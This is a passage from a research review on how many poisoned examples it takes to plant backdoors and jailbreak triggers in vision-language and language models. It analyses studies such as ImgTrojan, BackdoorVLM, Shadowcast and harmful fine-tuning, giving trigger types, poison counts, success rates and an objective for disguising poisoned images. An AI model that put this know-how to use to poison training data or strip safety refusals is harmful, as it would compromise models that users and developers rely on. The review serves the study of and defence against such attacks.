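For five answers, this is a little narrower than the 15% to 95% mentioned earlier, which came from a more cautious, exact method.

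The 0.0% for the fictional-character prompt at one image is just as uncertain, because zero harmful answers out of five is compatible with a true rate as high as 52%. The zero at nine images is more informative, because zero out of 45 rules out a rate above about 8%. The nine-image result is therefore better evidence that a weak prompt needs more than a handful of images.

All of these intervals assume that the answers are independent, but answers from a single fine-tuned model are not. The 460 answers from a 92-image model may have a further problem, because they cover only five different questions if every photograph got the same five.

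Asking the same one-image model 100 questions would measure precisely how vulnerable that model is, but not how often a single poisoned image works. Measuring that would require perhaps 20 models, each fine-tuned with a different photograph and a different shuffle. The fine-tuning takes little enough compute to make this practical.

### A larger model and a different one

Tao and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with nine poisoned images. GPT-3.5 labelled 27.3% of its answers harmful with the role-play prompt and 22.2% with the fictional-character prompt. Llama Guard labelled 8.9% and 15.6% harmful. Without poisoning, the larger model had given harmful answers to 10.6% of plain requests by GPT-3.5's labels and 0.0% by Llama Guard's. The attack still had an effect, but its success rate with the role-play prompt was less than half the smaller model's 61.4%.

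The role-play prompt worked 85.7% of the time on the larger model and 48.6% on the smaller one when it was typed in directly, by GPT-3.5's labels, so better resistance to the prompt cannot explain the drop. The attack must become less effective at some step between the photograph and the request. Perhaps the larger model recited the prompt less reliably or was less inclined to obey a prompt it had written itself.

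The fictional-character prompt succeeded more often on the larger model than on the smaller one, where nine poisoned images had not worked. Tao and colleagues suggest that success rates are more stable in the larger model, but results from two prompts at one poison count are weak evidence for that. They report no result for the larger model with one poisoned image.

Qwen-VL-Chat, from a different model family, was harder to poison. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the success rate as judged by GPT-3.5 was 23.1% for the role-play prompt and 30.1% for the fictional-character prompt, compared with 11.3% when the researchers asked the unpoisoned model directly. Tao and colleagues report an improvement of roughly 20%, which fits the fictional-character prompt (18.8 points) but not the role-play prompt (11.8 points).

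The Qwen results look weaker still given how the researchers chose the test requests. For each prompt, they picked requests on which typing that prompt worked every time, yet the poisoned photographs worked less than a third as often. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, the photographs worked about two fifths as often as typing the fictional-character prompt, and more often than typing the role-play prompt.

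This gap between typing and reciting appears with both prompts and is consistent with what Tao and colleagues suspect, that the markers in Qwen's chat format weaken the attack. But Qwen-VL-Chat was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer the model's behaviour, and that could explain the gap too. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but testing the same model without the markers could.

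Asking the harmful question directly, without first requesting a description, mostly removed the effect on Qwen-VL-Chat, as it had on the smaller LLaVA. The success rate was 12.4% with the fictional-character prompt and 8.1% with the role-play prompt, compared with a baseline of 11.3%. The exception was the larger LLaVA with the fictional-character prompt, where asking directly worked almost as often as asking in two steps (21.4% versus 22.2%).

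### No one has repeated the one-image test

Nobody outside the original group appears to have published a replication with one to ten poisoned images. *BackdoorVLM* reuses ImgTrojan's trigger image and reports 99.7% success on LLaVA, but with about 1% of the training data poisoned. Ge and colleagues retrained models with one poisoned image but didn't report their success rates.

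## Do other kinds of trigger need more examples?

ImgTrojan's triggers are single photographs, but an attacker might prefer a trigger that works on any image, such as a small patch, or with any request, such as an odd word. The model then has to learn a rule instead of memorising one photograph, and Chen and colleagues' face-recognition network needed about ten times as many examples to do that. In VLMs, however, reusable triggers are not always harder to plant. A rare word is about as easy to plant as a fixed image, while a patch of noise can fail completely with the same number of poisoned examples.

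### Two hundred poisons, five triggers

*BackdoorVLM* compares many triggers for unsafe compliance at the same poison count. The researchers mixed 200 poisoned examples into 20,000 clean ones (captions, questions about images and longer dialogues). They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the mixture for two epochs (passes through the data), with the vision encoder frozen. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request and the trigger with a compliant answer. They also added harmful requests without the trigger, answered with refusals, so that the model would learn to comply only when the trigger was present.

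These are the percentages of harmful requests that the models answered:

| Trigger | LLaVA, with trigger | LLaVA, without | Qwen, with trigger | Qwen, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word in the request | 99.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| One fixed image | 99.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Cartoon picture blended into the image | 95.4% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 5.6% |
| Small noise patch | 32.3% | 26.1% | 37.2% | 15.4% |
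| Wave pattern added to the image | 31.0% | 28.2% | 34.6% | 13.3% |
| Original model, no fine-tuning | – | 35.6% | – | 7.5% |

The noise patch and the wave pattern hardly worked on LLaVA. They had some effect on Qwen, where the patch raised compliance by about 22 points.

The compliance rates without the trigger show what happens when a model fails to notice it. Suppose the patch is invisible to the model. The training data then contains what look like the same harmful requests, with a compliant answers and b refusals. If p is the probability of complying, training minimises

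−a log p − b log(1 − p)

and the minimum is at p = a/(a + b). With equal numbers of each, the model would comply half the time, whether or not the patch was there. The measured rates are lower than that, but they fit the general picture of a model that has learned from both sets of answers and can't reliably tell when each applies. On Qwen, the failed patch trigger left the model about twice as compliant on ordinary images as the original (15.4% against 7.5%). A botched hidden switch can therefore weaken refusals in general.

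When the trigger worked, the added refusals lowered compliance without it. LLaVA's compliance without the trigger fell from 35.6% to 0.0%, so an ordinary safety test would have rated the poisoned model safer than the original. The benchmark counts only the compliant examples as poison, but the attacker would also have to supply the refusals. With one refusal per harmful request, the total is about 400 examples instead of 200.

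### Why a noise patch is hard to learn

The noise patch was 30 pixels wide and appeared at a random place in each image. A patch that size covers about 0.8% of a 336-by-336-pixel image, the input size for LLaVA-1.5's encoder. The blended cartoon covered the whole image at 20% opacity.

Random placement probably made the patch harder to learn. The encoder divides an image into 576 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and produces a vector for each. A 30-pixel patch usually touches nine squares, so with 200 poisons each square contains part of the patch in only about three training images. The patch also lines up with the grid differently from image to image, so the encoder rarely receives the same squares of noise. The language model does not have to learn every position separately, but it never receives one consistent signal.

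With 1,000 poisoned examples, or about 5%, LLaVA complied with 99.7% of harmful requests when the patch was present and 0.3% when it was absent. (Another table in the benchmark gives 97.1% for what appears to be the same set-up, so differences of two or three points mean little.) The rate for the blended picture stayed about where it was, at 96.4%. The rate for the wave pattern was only 66.1%, and LLaVA complied with 16.3% of requests without it. *BackdoorVLM* nevertheless describes all the image triggers as consistently successful at this number of examples.

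This patch needed between 200 and 1,000 poisons, but they may not all have to be different. The researchers had only 200 harmful requests for training, so the 1,000 poisons probably include several answers to each. They also trained on the 200-poison data for up to five epochs, and report that the patch's success rose quickly in the first few, except for planted behaviours that depend on what the image shows. Repeating the same examples seems to partly substitute for adding new ones.

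*Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for why image triggers are harder to plant than text triggers: developers usually freeze the large vision encoder. This can't fully explain the difference. With 1,000 poisons, the patch worked 97.1% of the time when *BackdoorVLM* trained only the language model, and just as often when it trained only the encoder. The frozen encoder must therefore pass on enough information about the patch for the language model to use. Unfreezing the encoder might still reduce the number of poisons needed, but *BackdoorVLM* didn't test that with 200 poisons.

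Size matters as well. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested patches of different sizes and found lower success with patches 5 or 10 pixels wide than with larger ones. Yet size alone does not decide whether a trigger works, as *ProjLens* (2026) shows. Its researchers trained only LLaVA-1.5's projector, with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, and got these results:

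| Trigger | Planted behaviour | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | Refusing harmless questions | 91.8% |
| Noise in one part of the image | Refusing harmless questions | 7.65% |
| Small patch | Refusing harmless questions | 1.5% |
| Colour patch in a fixed place | Adding a set phrase to the answer | 98.3% |
| Icon in a random place | Describing a different picture | 97.0% |

The small triggers in the last two rows worked, although the first three rows suggest that a trigger has to cover the whole image. The planted behaviours differ, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, a fixed position gives the model a consistent signal, and an encoder trained on captioned pictures has learned to recognise things like icons anywhere in an image, whereas local noise has neither advantage.

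*ProjLens* tested how visible each trigger was to the language model by training a small classifier to detect it from the projector's output. The classifier did well on the triggers that worked and badly on the small patch, finding only 11% of the images that contained it. This fits the idea that a trigger fails when the model can't distinguish it from ordinary image content. But the classifier's input was only an average over all parts of the image, which would dilute a small patch even if the language model could detect it.

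*ProjLens* also planted a jailbreak, using an oil-painting style as the trigger, with an 82% success rate. ImgTrojan hardly worked when only the projector was trainable, but the projector in *ProjLens* had an easier task. It only had to signal that the image looked like a painting, while ImgTrojan's had to make the language model recite a paragraph.

The 82% is less impressive because the original model already gave harmless answers to only 25% of the harmful requests. Fine-tuning raised that to 99.2% on ordinary images, so the attack mostly taught the model to refuse harmful requests except when the image was a painting. It also lowered the model's score from 80.2% to 62.5% on POPE, a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't in the image.

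### Two hundred copies of one image

*BackdoorVLM* reports near-perfect results for a fixed-image attack it labels "ImgTrojan", but it changes the original attack in ways that make this a different experiment, so the results are not strong support for the original.

The poisoned examples pair the image directly with compliant answers to harmful requests, so they don't train the model to output a jailbreak prompt. All 200 examples also use the same image, whereas each of Tao and colleagues' photographs had only one poisoned caption. The benchmark therefore shows that 200 examples are enough to make one image a reliable trigger, but not whether one example would be enough.

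The benchmark also scores attacks differently, by how the model's answer begins. In the training data, the compliant answers all open with the same phrase of agreement and the refusals with the same apology, and the benchmark uses those openings to decide whether an attack worked. This avoids the disagreements between judges that affect ImgTrojan's results, but it doesn't measure whether the answer contains anything harmful. An attack could count as a success even if the model agreed and then wrote something useless. The rule also suits models trained on those phrases better than it suits the original model, so the baselines of 35.6% and 7.5% may not be strictly comparable with the other results.

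The direct pairing may explain why Qwen was so much easier to poison here than the earlier Qwen model was in Tao and colleagues' experiment. They suspected that Qwen's chat format makes it less likely to follow a jailbreak prompt it generated itself. If so, an attack that doesn't require the model to generate one would avoid the problem.

### Why text triggers crowd out image triggers

Text triggers are easy for a VLM to detect. A rare word always produces the same tokens, and they reach the language model without passing through an encoder and projector. In *BackdoorVLM*, 200 examples of each text trigger (a rare word, a set of rare words or an added sentence) produced at least 99.7% compliance on both models.

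The benchmark also tested models trained on examples that contained a text trigger and an image trigger together. When the triggers were a rare word and a noise patch, the models learned the word and ignored the patch. LLaVA complied with 99.9% of harmful requests when both were present, 99.9% with only the word, and 0.0% with only the patch. Qwen's figures were 99.6%, 99.2% and 3.6%.

This may be because training changes the model most when it gives the target token a low probability. The model quickly learns to predict the compliant answer from the word alone, which leaves no training signal for learning the patch. Consistent with this, the combined trigger worked almost every time after one epoch, and four more epochs did not make the patch work by itself.

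To force the models to use both triggers, the researchers added examples that contained only one of them and kept the normal answer. The result depended on the image trigger:

| Triggers, on LLaVA | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word and randomly placed noise patch | 19.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| Short nonsense string and optimised patch in a fixed corner | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.3% |

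With the noise patch, the attack mostly failed because the model could not distinguish examples with both triggers from examples with only the word. With the optimised patch, the model learned almost perfectly to comply only when both triggers were present. An algorithm had designed that patch to make poisoned images cluster tightly in the encoder's output, which makes the patch much easier for the model to detect. *BackdoorVLM* concludes that text dominates even with the extra examples. For jailbreaks with the optimised patch, I think the results instead suggest that the model uses the image trigger when it can detect the patch and the text alone is not enough.

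Text triggers dominate in other kinds of model too. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) found that image generators poisoned with both text and image triggers responded almost entirely to the text. It suggests that text produces stronger and more consistent training signals than images. In robot-control models, *AttackVLA* (2025) found that a text trigger worked better alone than with a visual one.

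An attacker may not need any poisoned images to create an image trigger. Wang and colleagues planted text triggers in 13 VLMs using text-only examples. They then altered images so that the projector's output resembled the model's internal vector for the trigger word. In most of the combinations they tested, these images set off the planted behaviour more often than unaltered ones. Computing such an image requires the model's weights, which an attacker who can only tamper with training data doesn't have.

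### Somewhere between three and thirty

*BackdoorVLM* has no results below 200 poisons. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, went much lower while testing a defence called CleanSight. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B's projector on 3,000 questions about images, and made the model answer with a fixed, harmless phrase whenever the trigger was present. Before they applied the defence, the success rates were:

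| Poisons out of 3,000 | Patch in the upper left | Blended cartoon | Hidden pattern, different in each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 100% | 87.5% | 57.0% |
| 300 | 98.8% | 92.6% | 37.1% |
| 1,500 | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |

All three triggers failed with three poisoned pairs, and the patch worked every time with 30. The hidden pattern was the hardest to learn, which makes sense because it changes the pixels differently in every image.

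The hidden pattern also worked less often with 300 poisons (37.1%) than with 30 (57.0%). The percentages in the table are all consistent with a test of 256 questions, and in a test of that size, the choice of questions wouldn't explain such a large drop. More poison probably didn't weaken the trigger, so the most likely cause is variation between training runs. If two runs can differ by 20 points, a dose-response curve with one model per dose can easily be misleading.

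Three poisons may have taught the model something even before the success rate jumped from 0% to 100%. An attack counts as successful only if the model produces the phrase, which usually requires the phrase to be more probable than a normal answer. The phrase's probability could therefore rise a long way without changing the success rate. In *ProjLens*, for example, poisoning raised the normalised probability of the planted refusal on images without the trigger from 13.3% to 50.9%, though the model almost never gave that refusal.

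In *BackdoorVLM*, the blended cartoon worked with 200 poisons and the patch did not, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiment the patch worked slightly better than the cartoon with 30. Both studies used 30-pixel patches and cartoons at 20% opacity, but Zhang and colleagues always put the patch in the same corner. This supports the idea that the patch failed in *BackdoorVLM* because it was placed randomly, although the two studies also trained different parts of the model on different data.

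The number of poisons needed to teach a model a fixed phrase is a poor guide to the number needed for unsafe compliance, which could be higher or lower, so 30 may or may not be enough to unlock harmful answers. A fixed phrase seems easier to learn, since the model has no refusals to overcome and always gives the same answer, but *BackdoorVLM*'s results are mixed. With 200 blended-cartoon poisons, Qwen complied with harmful requests 69.0% of the time but added a fixed phrase to its answers only 29.9% of the time. With 1,000 wave-pattern poisons, LLaVA complied 66.1% of the time and added the phrase 99.8% of the time.

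### Small counts for misleading captions

An earlier attack, *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), needed only a few dozen poisons to make LLaVA-1.5 misidentify a whole category of ordinary pictures. For example, the model described photographs of Donald Trump as showing Joe Biden. The trigger is the category itself, so the user doesn't have to add anything to the image.

The poisoned pairs look innocent. Each shows a picture of Biden with a caption about Biden, but the attacker has changed the pixels very slightly so that the vision encoder produces features like those of a picture of Trump. The attacker looks for the poisoned image x_p that solves

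min ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂, subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖_∞ ≤ 8/255

where F is the encoder, x_o a picture of Trump and x_d the original picture of Biden. The constraint keeps every colour value within 8 steps, out of 255, of the original. The model then learns to associate Trump-like features with captions about Biden.

Xu and colleagues added between 5 and 200 of these pairs to 3,500 clean ones and tested the models on 200 new pictures per task. With about 30 poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. With more than 50, it succeeded more than 95% of the time on the Trump and Biden task, and more than 80% of the time at making the model confuse a car's engine warning light with its low-fuel light. Training lasted one epoch, so the model saw each poisoned pair once.

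This rule had to work on unseen pictures, yet it took far fewer poisoned examples than *BackdoorVLM*'s noise patch. The main reason is probably that the encoder already gives different photographs of the same person similar features, so the model only had to learn to associate those features with a new name.

The method does not work for every pair of concepts. *BackdoorVLM* tried it with 200 poisons to make LLaVA and Qwen call cars bananas, and it failed completely on both models. The paper attributes this to the attack being designed for similar concepts. Cars are also common in everyday photographs, so the 20,000 clean examples probably included many correctly described cars, which may have counteracted the poison. Clean data is much less likely to contain an attacker's nonsense word or noise patch.

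Xu and colleagues also got models to describe junk food as healthy and video games as good for physical health. The clean model already made the video game claim about roughly half of the test pictures, so the success rate for that task starts from a high baseline. They used GPT-3.5 to judge these tasks, and it agreed with people on 99% of a sample. Judging whether an answer calls food healthy is evidently easier than judging whether an answer is harmful.

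None of these tasks involved a refusal. If they had, the poisoned pairs would no longer look normal, because a jailbreak prompt or a harmful answer doesn't fit an innocent photograph the way a caption about Biden fits a picture of him.

Optimising the images can still make each poisoned example more effective. In *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*, optimised changes to the poisoned images significantly raised the success of a text trigger, while random noise of the same strength made almost no difference. *DPOison-VL* (2026) slightly alters images in preference data, which teaches a model which of two answers is better, and reports high success with 2% of that data poisoned.

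For image triggers that unlock harmful answers, *BackdoorVLM* still comes closest to showing how the success rate changes with the number of poisons. It compares 200 and 1,000 poisons for three triggers on one model. The blended cartoon trigger already worked 95.4% of the time with 200, so its threshold could be anywhere below that.

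## Can a few dozen examples remove refusals without any trigger?

An attacker who wants a model to comply with every harmful request, whatever image comes with it, has no use for a trigger. In text-only models, ten examples can be enough. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chatbots of the time on small sets of harmful requests with harmful answers. They then gave each model 330 other harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The models gave fully harmful answers at these rates:

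| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Training lasted five epochs, so with ten examples Llama's weights changed only five times. The GPT-3.5 run cost less than $0.20.

These training sets contained only harmful examples, so the poison fraction was 100% at every dose. The experiment shows that ten harmful examples can remove a model's refusals, but not that ten in a set of 10,000 would. Training and testing also used the same system prompt (a standing instruction to the model), which told the model always to carry out users' instructions. Before this training, the models mostly refused despite that prompt, but afterward it may have acted partly as a trigger.

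Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also make a model comply with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples in which the model takes on an obedient new identity and answers innocent requests. After five epochs of training on these, Llama gave harmful answers to 72.1% of the test requests and GPT-3.5 to 49.1%. GPT-3.5's rate rose to 87.3% after ten epochs. The test requests again used the wording from training.

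Both models are now outdated, but the weakness persists. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that training Llama-2 and Mistral models on mathematics, sentiment labels or code made them answer more harmful requests, and that adding harmful examples made the problem worse. The choice of harmless data also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes work by He and colleagues in which fine-tuning weakened refusals when the ordinary examples were chosen for their similarity to harmful ones, either in the model's internal representations or in their effect on its weights.

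### Harmful examples in ordinary visual data

Developers of VLMs may be poisoning their own models by accident. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, ran Llama Guard over LLaVA-1.5's instruction data and found 247 unsafe examples, including sexual content, insults and jailbreak prompts. That is about 0.04% of roughly 665,000 examples. They then retrained LLaVA without the flagged examples and compared it with Vicuna, the language model it was built from. These are the percentages of 200 unsafe text requests that each model answered:

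| Model size and training method | Vicuna | LLaVA, all data | LLaVA, flagged data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, full fine-tuning | 9.5% | 26.5% | 22.5% |
| 7 billion, LoRA | 9.5% | 31.0% | 21.5% |
| 13 billion, full fine-tuning | 5.5% | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| 13 billion, LoRA | 5.5% | 14.5% | 10.5% |

In the smaller model, the 247 examples account for 4 of the 17 points lost with full fine-tuning and 9.5 of the 21.5 points lost with LoRA. Four points is only eight answers, so these shares are rough. Llama Guard probably also missed some harmful examples, so the loss remaining after the clean-up may not all be due to harmless data.

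Lee and colleagues filtered their data before training and did not train a comparison model on the unfiltered data, so their experiment does not show how much further harmful content would have weakened refusals. Other researchers have also seen refusals weaken during visual training. Every VLM in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) gave harmful answers more often than its underlying language model. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that further general-purpose fine-tuning weakened the refusals of a finished VLM, Qwen-2-VL-7B, even though only its language model was trainable.

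Visual training also makes models more willing to answer harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. Vicuna answered 74.0% of these and the smaller LLaVA 91.2%. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate a model's general willingness to answer from its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The usual measure of that ability is

d′ = z(share of harmless requests answered) − z(share of harmful requests answered)

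where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. By this measure, Vicuna scores 1.95 and LLaVA 1.98. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the scores are 2.28 and 2.33. So full fine-tuning hardly changed how well the models distinguished the two kinds of request. It made them readier to answer both.

This suggests that LLaVA could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Hundreds of thousands of helpful answers may have trained it to comply with nearly every request, or it may have lost its tendency to refuse while keeping the ability to recognize harmful requests. The two explanations predict the same scores.

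### How many harmful examples does a VLM need?

The smallest doses in the VLM experiments are about 150 examples, so whether a few dozen would be enough remains open. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Stealth Fine-Tuning*, tested VLMs that write out their reasoning before they answer. As a point of comparison for their own attack, they fine-tuned the models on 145 harmful examples from a public dataset, for three epochs. The paper doesn't state whether these examples included images. The rates of harmful answers to 520 requests, with GPT-5-Pro as the judge, were:

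| Model | Before | After 145 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 0.0% | 54.25% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 18.5% | 65.2% |

As in Qi and colleagues' experiment, the training set contained no clean data. Training on the harmful examples also harmed Qwen's other abilities. Its score on a test of mathematics with images fell from 61.1% to 45.0%.

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, varied the share of harmful training examples. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma3-4B on 1,500 image–text examples about faces, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% had answers full of racial stereotypes and the rest had harmless answers. They then asked the models 250 ordinary questions about unrelated pictures, and a judge scored the worst of three answers to each question from 0 (harmless) to 100. The average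 score was 1.4 for the original model, 39.1 with 10% harmful data (150 examples) and 70.7 with 100%.

The 39.1 score may be a mistake. The paper gives the same score and margin of error, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a model trained entirely on harmful data with a much smaller LoRA correction. Two different models are unlikely to match to the second decimal place on both numbers.

Even if the score is right, it measures how offensive the model's answers to ordinary questions are, not whether the model refuses harmful requests. A model could pick up stereotypes and still refuse to help with a crime. The total number of training examples was also always 1,500, so the poison count and the poison fraction rose together.

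### Three causes and their controls

A model that answers more harmful requests after fine-tuning may have learned from harmful examples, from harmless examples that reward compliance, or from neither. Any further training can overwrite some of what a model learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To isolate each cause, an experimenter needs two runs that differ only in that cause:

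| Cause | Run with the cause | Control without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Clean data plus k harmful requests with compliant answers | Clean data plus k harmless requests with answers of the same length and style |
| Reward for compliance | Clean data plus k harmless requests with compliant answers | Clean data plus k passages of plain text, with no request to comply with |
| Forgetting | Plain text only, with the same number of weight updates | The original model |

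None of the VLM experiments above includes all of these runs. Zong and colleagues removed the harmful examples but did not replace them with harmless ones in the same style. Gulati and Raval did not train a model on 1,500 harmless examples, so the result at their lowest dose combines the effect of 150 harmful examples with the effect of fine-tuning in general.

Yu and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of harmful content. They also trained Qwen on obedience data modelled on Qi and colleagues' ten examples, and it then gave harmful answers to 11.55% of requests, compared with 54.25% after training on harmful data. Harmful content may explain the gap, but the amount of training probably differed too. If they used the original ten examples, three epochs at their batch size of 16 would have meant about three weight updates, compared with nearly 30 for the 145 harmful examples. In Qi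 and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers 7.3% of the time after three epochs of obedience data and 49.1% after five.

Training settings can matter as much as the data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 ordinary instructions, after removing 1,902 examples related to safety. With the recommended settings, the model then gave harmful answers to 16.1% of requests. With a learning rate 2.5 times as high and batches one eighth the size, it did so for 46.4%. An experimenter who used the recommended settings for the clean run and the more aggressive ones for the poisoned run could mistake this 30-point difference for an effect of the poison.

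The before-and-after tests must also use the same kind of input. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attaching a blank image to a request clearly changed how readily models refused in 17 of 22 settings, making them stricter in ten and looser in seven. Comparing a language model's answers to text with a VLM's answers to text and images therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of including any image. Zong and colleagues avoided this by testing both models on the same text without images.

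### Does clean data dilute this kind of poison?

Any refusals in the clean data directly counteract this kind of poison, so dilution could matter more here than in a triggered attack.

Suppose a training set has k harmful requests with compliant answers and m clean examples, and that a share r of the clean examples are refusals of harmful requests. If the model treats all harmful requests alike, as it does when it fails to notice a trigger, training pushes its probability of complying towards

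p = k / (k + rm)

which means that the number of poisons needed for a given p is

k = rm × p / (1 − p)

The number of poisoned examples needed grows in proportion to the amount of clean data. If 0.1% of the clean examples are refusals, reaching 50% compliance takes 10 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones and 1,000 among a million. If the clean data has no refusals, r is zero and the formula doesn't predict that the number will grow. Ordinary helpful answers in the clean data could even make the model more likely to comply with unsafe requests.

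Studies of harmful fine-tuning, such as *Antibody* (2026), often report the amount of harmful data as a percentage of the dataset. One hypothesis is that the ratio of harmful answers to refusals matters more.

Qi and colleagues provide a partial test. They kept 100 harmful examples fixed, added different numbers of refusals, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the mixture:

| Refusals added | Compliance predicted by the formula | Harmful answers measured |
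|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 72.1% |
| 50 | 67% | 26.4% |
| 100 | 50% | 23.0% |

Refusals reduced compliance by more than the formula predicts, perhaps because the model started with a strong tendency to refuse, which the formula ignores.

A triggered version of the attack added three words to each of the 100 harmful requests and mixed in 100 refusals of requests without those words. The model then gave harmful answers 63.3% of the time with the trigger and 4.2% without it. When the attack used no trigger but still included 100 refusals, the rate was 23.0%. This comparison is the most direct support for the hypothesis, though it comes from one text-only model.

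The VLM evidence also suggests that the kind of clean data matters more than the amount. Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a safety dataset of about 3,000 examples, roughly two thirds of which involved harmful images or requests. They mixed it into LLaVA's full training data, where it made up 0.3% by their count. The 7-billion-parameter model went from answering 87.5% of harmful requests about harmless images to answering 0.9%. Several hundred thousand ordinary examples did not stop about 2,000 examples from teaching the model to refuse, so they might not stop a similar number from teaching it to comply.

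The 247 flagged examples had a much smaller effect among 665,000 examples than Qi and colleagues' 100 had alone. This seems to be evidence that a few dozen would not be enough. But the flagged examples were accidental and varied, and many were probably milder than examples chosen to be harmful, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference is due to dilution.

Refusal examples may also have to match the form of the attack. When Zong and colleagues used text-only refusals instead of VLGuard, LLaVA stopped answering harmful text requests but still answered 85.1% of the harmful requests about harmless images. Lee and colleagues found a similar gap in the other direction. Mixing VLGuard into their training data cut harmful answers from 96.2% to 3.1% on tests with images, but only from 54.4% to 44.8% on text. A developer's text-only refusals might therefore do little to dilute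 poisoned image–caption pairs.

Adding more refusals to the training data does not always make a model safer. When Qi and colleagues added 250 refusals to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, but with 1,000 refusals it was still 22.1%. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that too many safety examples can make a model reject harmless requests. Trained refusals can also be easy to bypass. *Safety Mirage* (2025) found that changing one word of an unsafe request could get a VLGuard-trained LLaVA to answer a request it had refused.

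To test the hypothesis directly on a VLM, researchers could keep 100 harmful image–text pairs fixed and increase the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, once with no refusals in the clean data and once with refusals making up a constant share of it. If the hypothesis is right, the attack should weaken steadily only when the clean data includes refusals.

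## In language models, does the share or the number of poisons decide?

Researchers have run this kind of test on text-only models, keeping the number of poisons fixed while adding clean data. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that whether an attack worked depended largely on the number of poisons and little on their share, even with 100 times as much clean data.

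### The habit of counting in percentages

Earlier studies of pretraining usually set the amount of poison as a percentage of the data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used 0.1% in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained five models, with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and then trained them further to act as chatbots. Three of the four planted behaviours survived: producing gibberish after a trigger, repeating the user's prompt after a trigger, and favouring a chosen product or false claim. The fourth, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably survive. The gibberish attack still worked when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001%.

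Poisoning a tenth of a percent of a trillion-token training set takes a billion tokens of the attacker's text. Zhang and colleagues argued that this was feasible. By an earlier estimate, an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before its regular snapshots, and Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the pretraining data they drew on. That would let an attacker poison a little under 0.3% of the data.

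Their experiment could not show whether the percentage was the right measure, because all five models trained on the same amount of data and 0.1% always meant the same number of poisoned tokens. Even after the 2025 results, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) still states its doses as 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% of tokens.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each got about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which makes good use of a fixed computing budget, so the largest model trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount. They poisoned each of the eight combinations of model and data with 100, 250 or 500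 documents at random positions and repeated every run with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

A poisoned document began like an ordinary one, then had a short trigger phrase followed by several hundred random tokens. The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger. To detect it, the researchers measured the perplexity of the model's output, which is high when the tokens are hard to predict:

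perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens) )

Here T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as unpredictable as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers tested 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the increase was over 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed at every size. The last column below shows how many documents the larger models would have needed if the share decided and 250 were just enough for the smallest:

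| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed if the share decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents in the 600-million-parameter model trained on half the usual data, where they made up about 0.0028% of the tokens. It succeeded with 250 in the largest model, where they made up 0.00016%. The share in the failed attack was 17 times as high as in the successful one, which is hard to explain if the share determines whether the attack works.

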